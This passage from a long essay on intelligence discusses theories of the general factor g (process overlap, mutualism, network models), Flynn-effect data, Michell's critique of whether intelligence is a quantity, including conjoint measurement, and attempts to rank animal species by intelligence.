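Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's. It holds that a test draws on processes specific to its material, such as words or shapes, and on several general-purpose executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. Scores on different tests correlate because the tests share these executive processes. The executive processes also act as a bottleneck. Suppose a puzzle requires getting both an executive part and a spatial part right. Someone who manages them 90% and 80% of the time solves 72% of the puzzles, if the two are independent. Someone who manages the executive part only 40% of the time can't solve more than 40%, however good they are with shapes, and the same limit applies to word puzzles that need the same executive part.

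If a bottleneck holds low scorers back on every test, their scores should correlate more strongly across tests than other people's do. Van der Maas and colleagues report that researchers have looked for this effect many times but have not replicated it consistently.

Conway and colleagues distinguish between a factor that causes test performance and one that results from it, as an index results from its components. Process overlap theory treats g as a result. A realist could object that a handful of executive processes that work together on every test are what we call g. That dispute is only verbal if people who are good at one of these processes are always good at the others. If some people are good at ignoring distractions but bad at holding a goal in mind, there are several abilities to measure.

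Network models leave out the common factor. The analyst draws each test as a point and links two tests if they still correlate when the scores on all the others are held constant. In the four-test table, each pair would have a link of 0.25. That network and a one-factor model describe the table equally well, but with real batteries one can fit better than the other. In *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a network fitted data from the Hungarian version of a widely used adult IQ test better than a model with g at the top did.

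This should not worry advocates of g too much. Analysts usually choose which links to keep from the same data, which gives the network an advantage. More importantly, a common cause that nobody has measured directly would also leave links between the tests. Even if a single cause had produced the four-test table, the links would be 0.25.

### Following g through a lifetime

If g emerges because abilities help one another develop, as mutualism holds, it should be weak in small children and grow stronger with age. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, estimated the strength of the general factor in 5,200 people aged from two and a half to 90. It rose only weakly up to about age ten, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in how many subtests each age group took. Gignac concluded that the data failed to confirm mutualism, but stressed the limitations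 of the study.

Gignac's data are weaker evidence against mutualism than they look. In the simulations by van der Maas and colleagues, raising the strength with which abilities help each other from 0.05 to 0.065 makes g reach its full strength before average ability starts to rise, so g could have finished strengthening by age two and a half. They also cite a study of infants aged seven and twelve months, whose scores on different tests correlated much less than those of older children. But their simulation of a shared cause also produced a strengthening g, so even a steep rise in g's strength in Gignac's data would not have shown that mutualism was right.

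The evidence from old age is mixed. *Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life* (2025) followed a Scottish group born in 1936 and found that their abilities became more closely related between the ages of 70 and 82. A shared cause, such as general deterioration of the brain, would explain this well. But the make-up of g also changed, with reasoning becoming more central and acquired knowledge less so. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that g is the same thing throughout life.

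A more direct approach is to test the same children repeatedly and see whether gains in one ability precede gains in another. In a 2026 study, Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese primary school pupils three times. Children who did better than their own usual level at associative learning (forming connections between pieces of information) tended to do better than their usual level at reasoning the next time, and the reverse also held. The researchers took this as evidence that the two abilities reinforce each other. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026) reanalysed the study using simulated data and judged the evidence inconclusive. *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* (2025) criticises research on this question for often using only two time points, small or selective samples, or school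 grades instead of proper tests.

A defender of mutualism could easily explain away a failed training experiment. In the model, final levels depend only on the abilities' limits and how strongly they help one another, so a course that improves a child's current reading without changing her limit has no lasting effect. Even raising the limit would do little for her other abilities. In the simulation with sixteen abilities, raising one limit by 1 point raises that ability by 1.14 points and each of the others by 0.19. An experimenter would need to test many children to detect the smaller gain.

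### Rising scores and weaker correlations

IQ scores rose by about three points per decade through most of the twentieth century, a rise psychologists call the Flynn effect. If g were a single cause and people had been gaining more of it, scores should have risen most on the tests that correlate most strongly with g. Most studies have found smaller gains on those tests than on others.

*Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024), a study by researchers in Austria, compared scores from 2005 and 2024 to see whether the correlations between subtests are changing. It used two representative samples of German speakers, 1,267 people in total, and six subtests whose questions worked the same way in both years. Scores rose on all six, by 0.18 to 1.24 standard deviations, while the share of variance that a single factor accounted for fell by 3.7 to 6.6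 percentage points.

Two other studies make this look less certain. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) used test data from 1,392 Austrian residents. Scores again rose on all six subtests, and the single factor's share fell from 90.8% in 2005 to 90.1% in 2011 and 89.2% in 2018, though the drop was not statistically significant. These percentages are also unusually high. If they were shares of total variance, as in the previous section, the subtests would have to correlate at about 0.89, far above the usual range, so they are probably not comparable with the usual 40 to 60%.

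*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016. Most scores rose, but the researchers found no systematic change in the correlations between tests. The sample was small and highly selected, so range restriction would have made a real change hard to detect.

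The Austrian group explains the weakening with a comparison to the decathlon. An athlete who concentrates on the high jump may gain more points there than she loses elsewhere, so her total rises but becomes a worse guide to her performance in any one event. Schools and jobs may now encourage similar specialisation. Another possible explanation is range restriction, since the biggest gains in the 2005–2024 comparison were among low scorers, which makes people's scores more alike.

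IQ totals can rise without a rise in the general factor, g. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* reports this pattern among older Europeans between 2005 and 2022. Defenders of g can accept this and say that the gains were in narrower skills. But then a higher IQ total isn't evidence of more g, at least when comparing generations.

### Akbay's circle

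The philosopher Gökhan Akbay (2025) argues in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* that the trouble goes back to how psychologists built the tests. In Akbay's view, they defined, measured and validated intelligence in a circle, refining each activity to agree with the others. Akbay calls this "degenerate bootstrapping".

Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test for American use, chose questions so that the average child would score 100 and the scores would roughly follow a bell curve. For the 1937 revision, he and Maud Merrill dropped questions that favoured one sex, and they judged the new test by its agreement with the old one. They saw part of the problem. To get equal units, they had to assume a bell curve in advance, which they compared to "lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps".

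David Wechsler, who designed the main rival test, objected that agreement with an older test is worthless unless the older test is valid. He also asked how school progress could validate a test that Binet had invented to improve on teachers' judgements. According to Akbay, Wechsler then used the same kinds of evidence for his own test. Factor analysis cannot validate the tests independently, because the factors come from correlations between the same tests.

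A measure can have a circular beginning and still become sound. The first instruments for measuring heat responded to both temperature and pressure, and physicists had no perfect thermometer to check them against. They improved the instruments and the theory of heat together, until the theory explained why a given instrument went wrong. Akbay complains that intelligence researchers improved their instruments without a comparable theory of what happens in the mind when someone solves a test question.

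This seems right about theory, but the reasoning is less circular than Akbay suggests. Test scores also predict how long people live, and no test maker can build that into the questions. As with job performance, though, this prediction does not require g to be one thing. Matzel and colleagues think the link between intelligence and health has a simple explanation, which is that people who reason better and know more make better decisions about things like smoking.

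### The realist's reply from the brain

The best way for a realist to avoid the circular reasoning is to find g somewhere other than in test scores. The best-known attempt is the parieto-frontal integration theory, which Rex Jung and Richard Haier published in 2007. It locates differences in g in a network of 14 brain areas, mostly in the parietal and frontal lobes. Areas at the back and sides of the brain process what the senses take in, parietal and temporal areas combine it, and frontal areas test hypotheses and make decisions. Studies have linked higher scores to shorter paths between the parietal and frontal areas. In an early scanning study, people who did better at visual puzzles used less brain energy while solving them.

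The evidence has become messier since then. When tasks are hard, people with high IQs show more activity in the relevant networks. In one study, children with higher IQs had thinner cortices when young, then went through a longer period of thickening. Akbay adds that researchers judge brain measures by how well they correlate with g, which is circular again. I think that is too harsh on the method, because a brain measure chosen with one set of tests could still fail on another. The larger problem for the realist is that people reach the same score with different brain sizes, cortical thicknesses and patterns of activity, so the network of 14 areas is not obviously one thing.

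Realists can also draw on newer studies. *Relationship between cognitive abilities and mental health* (2025) cites earlier research in which brain scans predicted g more accurately than they predicted any single task. We would expect this whether or not g is real, because adding up tests averages out what is peculiar to each. For example, if a brain measure correlates at 0.2 with each test in the four-test table, its correlation with the total is 0.8 ÷ √10, or about 0.25.

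Genetic evidence provides a stricter test. If one genetic factor lies behind many abilities, anything related to that factor should be related to each ability in proportion to how strongly the ability depends on it. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) tested this for a genetic g based on seven mental traits. Of 20 outside characteristics, 15 were significantly related to genetic g. Five did not fit the proportional pattern well, including educational attainment, lifespan and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. This is good but imperfect support for genetic g. Mutualism could also explain part of the result. In the two-ability equation, maths depends partly on the limit for reading, so a gene that affects only reading potential will also be associated with maths scores.

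Attempts to find a single biological cause have been less successful. Matzel and colleagues tested SV2, a protein that helps nerve cells release their chemical signals. It seemed a good candidate because nearly all nerve cells use it, but their animal experiments found no differences in SV2 that could account for differences in general ability. They are just as sceptical of David Geary's theory that g depends on mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. They object that clever people would then run faster too. Simple mental speed is not a much better explanation, since the time people take to make an easy decision correlates with IQ at only about 0.20.

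### What would decide the matter

The accounts agree about correlations in adults, so better evidence has to come from cases where they disagree:

| Evidence | One shared cause | Thomson's bonds | Mutualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that each need only one ability | Still correlate | Stop correlating | Still correlate |
| A lasting improvement to one ability in childhood | Stays with that ability | Helps only tests that share its bonds | Spreads slowly to other abilities |
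| One biological measure that matches g almost perfectly | Should exist | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

Van der Maas and colleagues name the last of these as the best way to refute mutualism. They add that a strong g in infancy, or a good correlation between infant and adult performance, would also count against it. The evidence on infants so far favours them. A 1949 study found essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years and at 18, but the infant tests may measure something else.

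A study could separate the accounts by following a large group of children from infancy with comparable tests and giving some of them, at random, a lasting improvement in one ability. No such experiment has settled the question, and van der Maas and colleagues allow that the full explanation may combine a few especially important processes, abilities that help one another, and overlapping tests. If so, g would have several causes whose importance could differ between people and between ages. Someone could still defend step 3 by treating the total as the amount of intelligence, as one might with the sum of Thomson's bonds, but would have to justify adding those abilities together that way.

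## Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Adding up someone's abilities gives an amount of intelligence only if the abilities themselves come in amounts. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argues that psychologists skipped this question. Measuring an attribute involves two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether the attribute is a quantity, and the instrumental task is to devise a way of estimating how much of it there is. The scientific task has to come first, because a procedure can produce numbers even when the attribute is not a quantity. Judges can score songs from 1 to 10 for how romantic they are, and may largely agree, but that doesn't show that romance comes in units.

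Length illustrates what makes an attribute a quantity. Any two different lengths differ by a third length, so a 5-metre plank is as long as a 3-metre plank and a 2-metre plank laid end to end, in either order. In 1901 the German mathematician Otto Hölder showed that if the levels of an attribute add up in this way and leave no gaps, then any level can be measured as some number of times any other.

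Evidence that an attribute is a quantity can be indirect. Temperature is a quantity, even though mixing two buckets of water at 20 degrees doesn't give water at 40 degrees. Michell complains that psychologists hardly looked for evidence of either kind, direct or indirect. Spearman tested how many abilities lay behind school marks, but his tests could not show whether those abilities came in amounts.

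Michell blames S. S. Stevens for making the omission respectable. In 1940 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science reported on attempts to measure sensations, including Stevens's scale of loudness. Its members from outside psychology denied that this was measurement. In 1946 Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule. Of the 44 books defining measurement that Michell found in a psychology library, 39 used a definition of Stevens's form, and none came close to the one physicists use. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *Measurement in Psychology* that social security numbers are measurements of people by Stevens's definition.

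Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, calls psychometrics pathological because its researchers accept the hypothesis that abilities are quantities without seriously testing it, then ignore or disguise the omission. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, suggests that psychologists did this because they needed numbers to win a place among the sciences, and later to win grants. These motives, even if real, have no bearing on whether abilities are quantities. Michell also concedes that the criticism would not apply to test designers who openly assumed the hypothesis and admitted that it still needed testing.

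### Averages that change places

Suppose the two members of group A score 1 and 9 on a test, and the two members of group B score 4 and 5. If we replace every score with its square root, everyone keeps the same rank:

| | Scores | Mean | Square roots | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 9 | 5 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| Group B | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 2, 2.24 | 2.12 |

Group A can have a higher mean test score than group B but a lower mean once every score is replaced by its square root, even though this leaves the ranking of individuals unchanged. Averages on the Mohs scale of mineral hardness also depend on which numbers are assigned to the ranks. A test that only ranks people therefore can't show which group is more intelligent on average.

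Claims about ratios and growth have the same problem. The person who scored 4 has four times the score of the person who scored 1, but only twice as much if we take square roots. Suppose a child scores 1, 4 and 9 in three successive years. Her gains are 3 and then 5, so her progress seems to be speeding up. If we take square roots, her scores are 1, 2 and 3, which is steady progress. If we take logarithms, they are 0, 0.60 and 0.95, so her progress is slowing down.

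Some comparisons hold on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. If the members of group C score 5 and 9, C beats B on all such scales, because its lower scorer beats B's lower scorer and its higher scorer beats B's higher scorer. The same is true of any large group that is ahead at every percentile. But researchers usually compare means, and Student and Read (2025) warn in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* that treating ordinal scores as interval scores can distort nearly any statistic except quantiles, such as the median.

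### Degrees that differ in kind

Intelligence tests may only rank people, as the scratch test only ranks hardness, and a better test could find amounts of intelligence only if it is a quantity. Michell thinks that some attributes, which he calls heterogeneous orders, have a real order but no amounts. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) takes an example from Immanuel Kant. The concepts human, primate, mammal, vertebrate and animal form an order, because each includes everything in the one before it. But what separates humans from other primates is neither more nor less than what separates mammals from other vertebrates, because the two differences are of different kinds.

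Michell believes mental abilities are like this. Suppose a maths test asks pupils to add 7 and 5, solve 3x + 2 = 11, and find the area under a curve. Moving from the first question to the second takes an understanding of unknowns, and moving from the second to the third takes an understanding of limits. A pupil who can answer all three is better at maths than one who can answer two, but it's hard to see what would make one of these steps twice as big as the other.

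Binet held a similar view of his own test. In 1905 he wrote that it could not measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid on top of one another as lengths can. It gave instead "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", though he added that "for the necessities of practice this classification is equivalent to a measure". Michell partly agrees, since most decisions that rely on test scores need only a ranking. A school that offers extra help to its ten lowest scorers doesn't need to know how far behind they are.

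If Michell is right, a number describes someone's ability poorly, and a list of what the person knows and can do describes it better. Teaching that helps pupils at one level might also do nothing for pupils at another, because the two groups lack different things.

But Michell's argument may rule out even a full ranking. His most detailed example is a twelve-level scale of independence in elderly people, which includes climbing stairs, bathing, walking and dressing. Anyone who can do everything another person can, and at least one thing more, is the more independent of the two. The philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, points out that this gives a full ranking only if everyone loses the abilities in the same order. If one woman can climb stairs but not bathe, and another can bathe but not climb stairs, neither is more independent,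 and they are not equal either. The same goes for two pupils who can each answer a maths question the other can't. On Michell's own account, then, these abilities would not even be ordinal. They would have only a partial order, in which some people can't be ranked against each other.

### What a test of quantity would look like

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a method, conjoint measurement, that can find evidence of amounts using only order. It applies when two things jointly produce a third, as a person's ability and a question's easiness together produce the chance of a right answer. The method looks at how far easiness makes up for a lack of ability. Suppose a tester divides people into three groups by ability and records what share of each group answers three questions correctly:

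| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low group | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Middle group | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| High group | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Abler groups do better on every question, and every group does better on easier questions. This pattern is called single cancellation, and it shows only that the groups and the questions can each be put in order.

To test whether intelligence comes in amounts, we can compare an abler group on a harder question with a less able group on an easier one. The middle group does better on the hard question (40%) than the low group does on the medium one (30%). If ability and easiness add up, the step in ability from low to middle must be bigger than the step in easiness from hard to medium. The high group also does better on the medium question (80%) than the middle group does on the easy one (75%), so the step from middle to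 high must be bigger than the step from medium to easy. The total difference in ability must then be bigger than the total difference in easiness, and the high group should do better on the hard question than the low group does on the easy one. It does worse (60% against 70%), so ability and easiness do not add up in these results.

In symbols, with capital letters for the groups' abilities and small letters for the questions' easiness:

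M + h > L + m

H + m > M + e

Adding the two lines and cancelling M and m, which appear on both sides, gives H + h > L + e. This requirement is called double cancellation, and the table violates it. No numbers for ability and easiness could add up to these results, even though both orders are perfect.

If the high group had answered the hard question correctly 72% of the time, the table would pass. Adding abilities of 0, 2 and 5.5 to easiness values of 0, 1 and 4 would then give nine totals in the same order as the nine percentages. Other numbers would work too, but the range of numbers that fit narrows with more groups and questions, and the result approaches an interval scale.

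Michell has shown that order accounts for exactly half of the structure of a quantity, and the table shows this on a small scale. It has 18 pairs of cells that differ in both group and question. In nine of them the abler group has the easier question, so order settles the comparison. The other nine depend on amounts, so a test has to examine those. Even a table that passes double cancellation does not prove quantity, since larger tables have to satisfy further conditions of the same type.

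Noise in real data can make a table break the rules by chance. Student and Read describe an early test by Perline and colleagues, who concluded that the responses of 490 people released on parole broke the rules, but made no allowance for sampling error. Student and Read used simulated answers to try a newer procedure, which compares the number of violations with the number expected by chance if ability and easiness did add up. It detected non-additive data quite consistently with 1,000 people but often missed them with 250. Michell's claim that nobody had seriously tried to test for quantity was always a little strong. Such tests are feasible, but they need more people than many psychological studies have.

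### Whether a good fit is enough

Many test designers think they have evidence that ability is a quantity, because their data fit the Rasch model. In this model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer equals the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. When data fit the model, ability seems to be measured in equal units. Michell objects that test designers usually discard the questions that fit badly, so a good fit among the remaining ones is weak evidence. With enough effort, a designer could choose a set of questions to fit almost any model.

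Michell's other objection is that the Rasch model's equal units come entirely from the pattern of people's errors, so error-free testing would remove them. If everyone answered every question up to their level correctly and every harder one wrongly, the results would rank people and questions but not show how far apart they were. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through haze, but finds them gone when the haze clears.

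This is less damning than it sounds, because noise can carry information about real amounts. A pair of scales that always tips towards the heavier side can only rank weights. If the scales tremble a little, two nearly equal weights will sometimes tip them the wrong way, and how often this happens indicates how close the weights are. But this works only if the trembling is the same for light weights and heavy ones, and test designers can't check that as a shopkeeper could, by piling up known weights. The psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma defends the Rasch model by saying that error-free results merely leave out information about distances. Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, answers that this presupposes there are distances to leave out. Heene seems right, and the Rasch model's success leaves open whether intelligence comes in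 amounts.

It is harder still to test whether the general factor, *g*, is a quantity. Spearman's theory treats a score as the sum of a general ability and a specific one, which is the form conjoint measurement needs. But according to Michell, whom Shalizi quotes, researchers would still need a way to identify levels of general ability and of each specific ability without using test scores, and a theory of problem solving that shows which tests draw on the same specific ability. They would also have to control everything else that affects the scores. In the maths example, the tester can at least give the same questions to different people, but nobody knows how to hold *g* fixed while changing the other influences on a score.

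### Thermometers and earthquakes

The best answer to Michell comes from the history of temperature. Early instruments could show only which of two things was hotter. Medieval followers of Aristotle argued that heat was a quality and so could not be a quantity, because two hot bodies together do not make a greater heat. Physicists nevertheless arrived at a quantitative scale, over centuries, as they improved their instruments and their theory of heat together. If a critic had declared in 1600 that temperature was merely ordinal, the critic would have been wrong. Larroulet Philippi asks whether anyone is in a better position to say this about human abilities, and examines four arguments that they are:

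- A greater amount has to consist of smaller amounts, as a loud sound does not consist of faint ones. This can't be a requirement, because it would exclude temperature and density.
- Nobody can conceive of the attribute in amounts. The nineteenth-century critic Johannes von Kries found it unfathomable that one pain could be exactly ten times as strong as another. But Gustav Fechner, the founder of the measurement of sensations, evidently could conceive of such things.
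- Different degrees have different causes, as when warmth turns into pain and other nerves become involved. But animals can be equally fit for survival because of longer legs or sharper sight, and few would conclude from this alone that fitness is not a quantity.
- Different degrees differ in kind. Larroulet Philippi accepts that a quantity must be uniform in some sense, but notes that von Kries and other early critics never explained how uniform it must be.

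Michell's argument from heterogeneous orders is a more careful version of the last argument, and it depends on what a test is supposed to measure. Michell takes mathematical ability to be the collection of things a person can do. Most theoretically minded test designers take it to be a hidden cause of those things. Michell's own discussion of temperature helps their case. Ice, water and steam differ in kind, but the temperatures at which they occur differ only in amount. Adding, solving equations and finding areas look different, but they could likewise be effects of a single underlying quantity.

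This reply leaves open the possibility of measurement without showing that anybody has measured anything. As Michell says, temperature turning out to be a quantity doesn't mean that every attribute that comes in degrees will. The comparison also makes psychology's prospects look better than they should, because people remember the attributes that physicists succeeded in measuring. Larroulet Philippi concludes that the burden is now on the optimists to propose a specific quantity and test it.

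Charles Richter's 1935 work on earthquakes shows what it takes to establish that something comes in amounts. Earlier scales graded earthquakes by a mixture of effects, such as panic, falling plaster and cracks in the ground, which is rather like grading intelligence by a mixture of tasks. Richter instead treated magnitude as whatever made the needle of a particular seismometer swing further, after allowing for other influences such as distance. This led to predictions that could fail. Different stations should give the same earthquake the same magnitude, and the ratio between the swings from two earthquakes should be the same at any distance. Seismologists later found problems with the scale and improved it.

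The closest example for a mental ability is the Lexile programme for measuring reading. It calculates how difficult a passage is from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words, before anyone takes the test. Researchers can then check whether easy and hard passages give the same estimate of a pupil's reading ability, and whether the ratio between two pupils' odds of success stays constant as passages get harder. Larroulet Philippi does not say that Lexile has succeeded, and thinks such programmes are exceptions in the human sciences. Michell would also require a theory of what makes one question need exactly twice as much ability as another, and quotes the psychometrician Susan Embretson's admission that for hidden attributes like these "there is no natural metric".

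### What an IQ point stands for

There is no good evidence yet that the difference in intelligence between IQs of 100 and 115 is as big as that between 130 and 145. The bell curve of IQs isn't evidence of this, because test makers convert raw scores to IQs in a way that produces the curve.

IQ's ability to predict other outcomes doesn't do much to show that equal IQ gaps are equal differences in intelligence either. Suppose every 15 points multiplied a person's true intelligence by 1.65. The step from 130 to 145 would then be 2.7 times as big as the step from 100 to 115. If IQs and school grades both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, true intelligence on this scale would correlate with grades at 0.47. So two scales that disagree greatly about the size of these gaps would predict grades almost equally well, and grades have no agreed unit that could decide between them. An employer or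 a school can use IQ to choose between applicants without knowing which scale is right, but someone who says that one person is twice as intelligent as another, or that a gap between two groups has doubled, needs to know.

The optimists' reply to Michell also depends on step 2, because it assumes that a hidden cause produces the test results. If *g* is only the total of many separate abilities, as it is in Thomson's bonds model and in mutualism, that cause may not exist.

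Shalizi thinks Michell's idea of measurement is too narrow. A position in space takes three numbers and a genome is a string of letters, yet finding out either one seems like measurement. In the same way, a psychologist could measure a mind by recording a profile of many abilities. This would be a respectable science of intelligence, but there might be no way to rank two people with different profiles, and psychologists would have to give up the claim that intelligence is a single amount.

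## Ranking animal species by intelligence

Step 4 of the argument requires a ranking that covers other kinds of mind as well as human ones. Most people already have a rough one, with humans at the top, then apes, monkeys, dogs, rats, birds and fish. The idea goes back to Aristotle's scale of nature, which ordered living things from lower to higher. According to Intropsych's *Early Comparative Psychology*, psychologists from Darwin's day until about the 1930s assumed that species formed a "phylogenetic scale" from stupidest to brightest.

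### Rungs and branches

The assumption outlasted the 1930s. In 1965 the psychologist M. E. Bitterman compared how goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys learned, sorted the results into "fishlike" and "ratlike", and wrote of what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale". William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this way of thinking in 1969. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) sets out their argument that evolution is a tree, with living species at the tips of its branches. Rats did not descend from goldfish; the two share an ancestor that lived over 400 million years ago, and both lineages have been evolving since. Lining up a fish, a turtle, a pigeon and a rat therefore can't show the stages through which intelligence evolved, and no living species is higher on the tree than another.

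This removes one reason for ranking species, but it doesn't show that a ranking is impossible. We can rank whales, horses and mice by weight, although none of them is higher on the evolutionary tree. Ranking species by intelligence would require measuring it, as we do with weight.

Greenberg, replying to Campbell and Hodos, defends the idea of evolutionary improvement and a modified ladder made of levels of complexity. Macphail grants that levels would make sense if intelligence had evolved everywhere by adding the same devices in the same order. But if two species evolved their abilities in different ways, there would be little point in calling those abilities two grades of the same thing.

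### Why an animal fails a test

An animal can fail a test because it can't see the difference between two signals, doesn't want the reward, or has no hands to work the apparatus. Psychologists call these influences contextual variables. Experimenters can't make them equal across species, because it makes no sense to ask whether a goldfish is exactly as hungry as a rat. Bitterman proposed repeating the test at many levels of hunger, with many rewards and so on, to see whether the species always failed. This takes so long that researchers have rarely done it.

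One of Bitterman's comparisons shows how a difference between species can mislead. When rats that had been running for 256 food pellets suddenly got only 16, they slowed to below the speed of rats that had always run for 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 swam as fast as ever. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations, and so can be disappointed, while fish do not. But rats don't always react this way. When the reward is sugar water that becomes weaker, rats in a runway don't slow below those that always got the weaker solution. Rats about 24 days old show the effect clearly for milk but barely for pellets. Bitterman later found that goldfish do learn to connect one signal with another, which was what he had meant by forming expectations.

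Pigeons are a similar case. In a radial maze, an animal collects food from several arms and does best if it avoids arms it has already emptied. In 1981 a team found that pigeons were much worse at this than rats, and attributed the difference to pigeons' poor memory for places. In 1985 William Roberts and Nelly Van Veldhuizen made small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the earlier team's rats.

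A test may have no fair version for some animals. JEHS writes in *The Problem with “Animal Intelligence”* that no one has worked out how to give a sperm whale the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises itself.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail reviewed the experiments on vertebrates in 1982 and concluded that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence, in kind or in degree, among the non-human species. He proposed that psychologists accept the null hypothesis, that there is no difference, until some species kept failing a task however the experimenters varied the conditions. He made an exception for humans, who in his view have the same basic intelligence as other vertebrates plus an inborn device for acquiring language. If he is right, a ranking of vertebrates by intelligence can only separate humans from all the others.

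Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, calls the demand for repeated failures unfair because journals seldom publish failures. Repeated failures also can't show that a species lacks an ability, since there is always another reward or apparatus to try, whereas a single good success shows that it has one. Macphail's definition of intelligence makes differences between species even harder to find. He would not count songbirds' ability to learn songs, which many other birds lack, as a difference in intelligence if the birds did equally well on everything else. That is reasonable if intelligence means a general capacity, as a realist needs it to.

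In *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), psychologists at the University of Auckland argue from work on birds that intelligence does vary between species. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species* (2020), a review, agrees with Macphail that species do not differ in kind, but argues that they do differ in degree. It proposes that species differ in how much an experimenter has to adjust the conditions before the animals succeed. This is a sensible way to find differences that Macphail's rule would miss. But an animal may need a lot of adjustment because it is less intelligent or because the test suited it badly from the start.

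### One dimension across primates

The case for ranking species is strongest for primates, because most of them have good eyesight and usable hands, so one apparatus suits many species. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, collected published experiments on 24 genera (groups of closely related species) that used 30 procedures, such as getting food around an obstacle or remembering where it was. Their statistical model gave each genus one number for general ability and allowed for special talents at particular kinds of problem, but they found no reliable ones. The general number alone predicted which genus did better in 194 of 229 comparisons, or 84.7%.

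This is good evidence for some general ability, though 85% is further from a strict ranking than it sounds. Suppose species A, B and C finish in the order A, B, C on one test and A, C, B on another. The ranking A, B, C gets five of the six pairwise comparisons right, or 83%. A beats the others on both tests, but B and C each beat the other once, so neither outranks the other.

Deaner and colleagues also fitted their numbers to the same comparisons that they then predicted, which makes the predictions look more accurate. They used only procedures that had shown a difference between genera, and none that tested social skills. In their ranking, great apes did better than every other group, but the data barely separated gibbons, monkeys and prosimians (lemurs and their relatives). Even the great apes lost once to macaques, in a test that put objects in clear plastic bins. The bins later turned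 out to be very distracting for some species.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, used reports of behaviour instead of tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles for cases of primates inventing solutions, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food, and added an existing collection of cases of deception. After adjusting for how much scientists had studied each of the 62 species, they found that all five measures correlated with one another, with coefficients between 0.51 and 0.74. One component accounted for 65% of the variance, compared with 20% if the measures had been unrelated. Closely related species may have inherited the same habits, so they are not independent evidence, and adjusting for this reduced the share to 53%.

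The scores from Reader and colleagues also correlate fairly well with laboratory results (about 0.6 across 18 cases). Apes again came out well ahead, and monkeys did not score significantly higher than prosimians. High scores seem to have evolved separately at least four times, in apes, macaques, baboons and the capuchin monkeys of Central and South America. So a general dimension of intelligence can exist without matching the old ladder, which ranks species by their closeness to humans.

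Direct tests of individual animals give more evidence that species have particular strengths. *A Modular Mind* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed results from 99 animals of seven primate species on 17 tasks with comparable procedures. The tasks covered self-control, memory, tracking hidden food as it moved, and choosing the cloth or string that would pull food closer. Overall differences between species accounted for 17% of the variance, and differences specific to one kind of task accounted for another 17%. *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs* compared lemur species on four tasks and found two components, which accounted for 38.5% and 29.7% of the variance.

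Rankings also depend on whether they include social tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a study in which chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children did about equally well on problems about the physical world, but the children did far better on problems about other individuals. Without the social tasks, the two groups would nearly tie.

### General factors within a species

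A dimension that distinguishes species may not distinguish individuals within a species. For example, larger mammal species tend to live longer, as elephants do compared with mice, but large dog breeds die younger than small ones. Evidence that individual animals have something like *g* therefore has to come from testing many members of one species.

The best-known work is on mice. Louis Matzel's group gave mice five learning tasks, and in several experiments the first factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variance, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. That is close to the 40 to 60% found in people, but a high share is easier to get with fewer tasks. If five tasks all correlate equally, correlations of only about 0.23 to 0.29 are enough to produce 38 to 43%. Amici and colleagues also object that the mouse tasks are basically all spatial, so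 they would correlate even if mice differed only in their sense of place.

Results for other species vary. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of cotton-top tamarins, found a general factor among 22 monkeys. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees on 15 kinds of problem and found that one factor was not enough to explain the results. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports weak correlations among four tasks in pheasants, some of them negative. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs, but the researchers consider it only a statistical construct unless other evidence supports it.

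Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed this research and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They added that researchers still have to show, especially in primates, that the statistical factor is general intelligence. Work by Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues shows why this is needed. They looked at several animal tests of one supposed ability, holding back an impulse, and found no clear pattern of correlation even among those.

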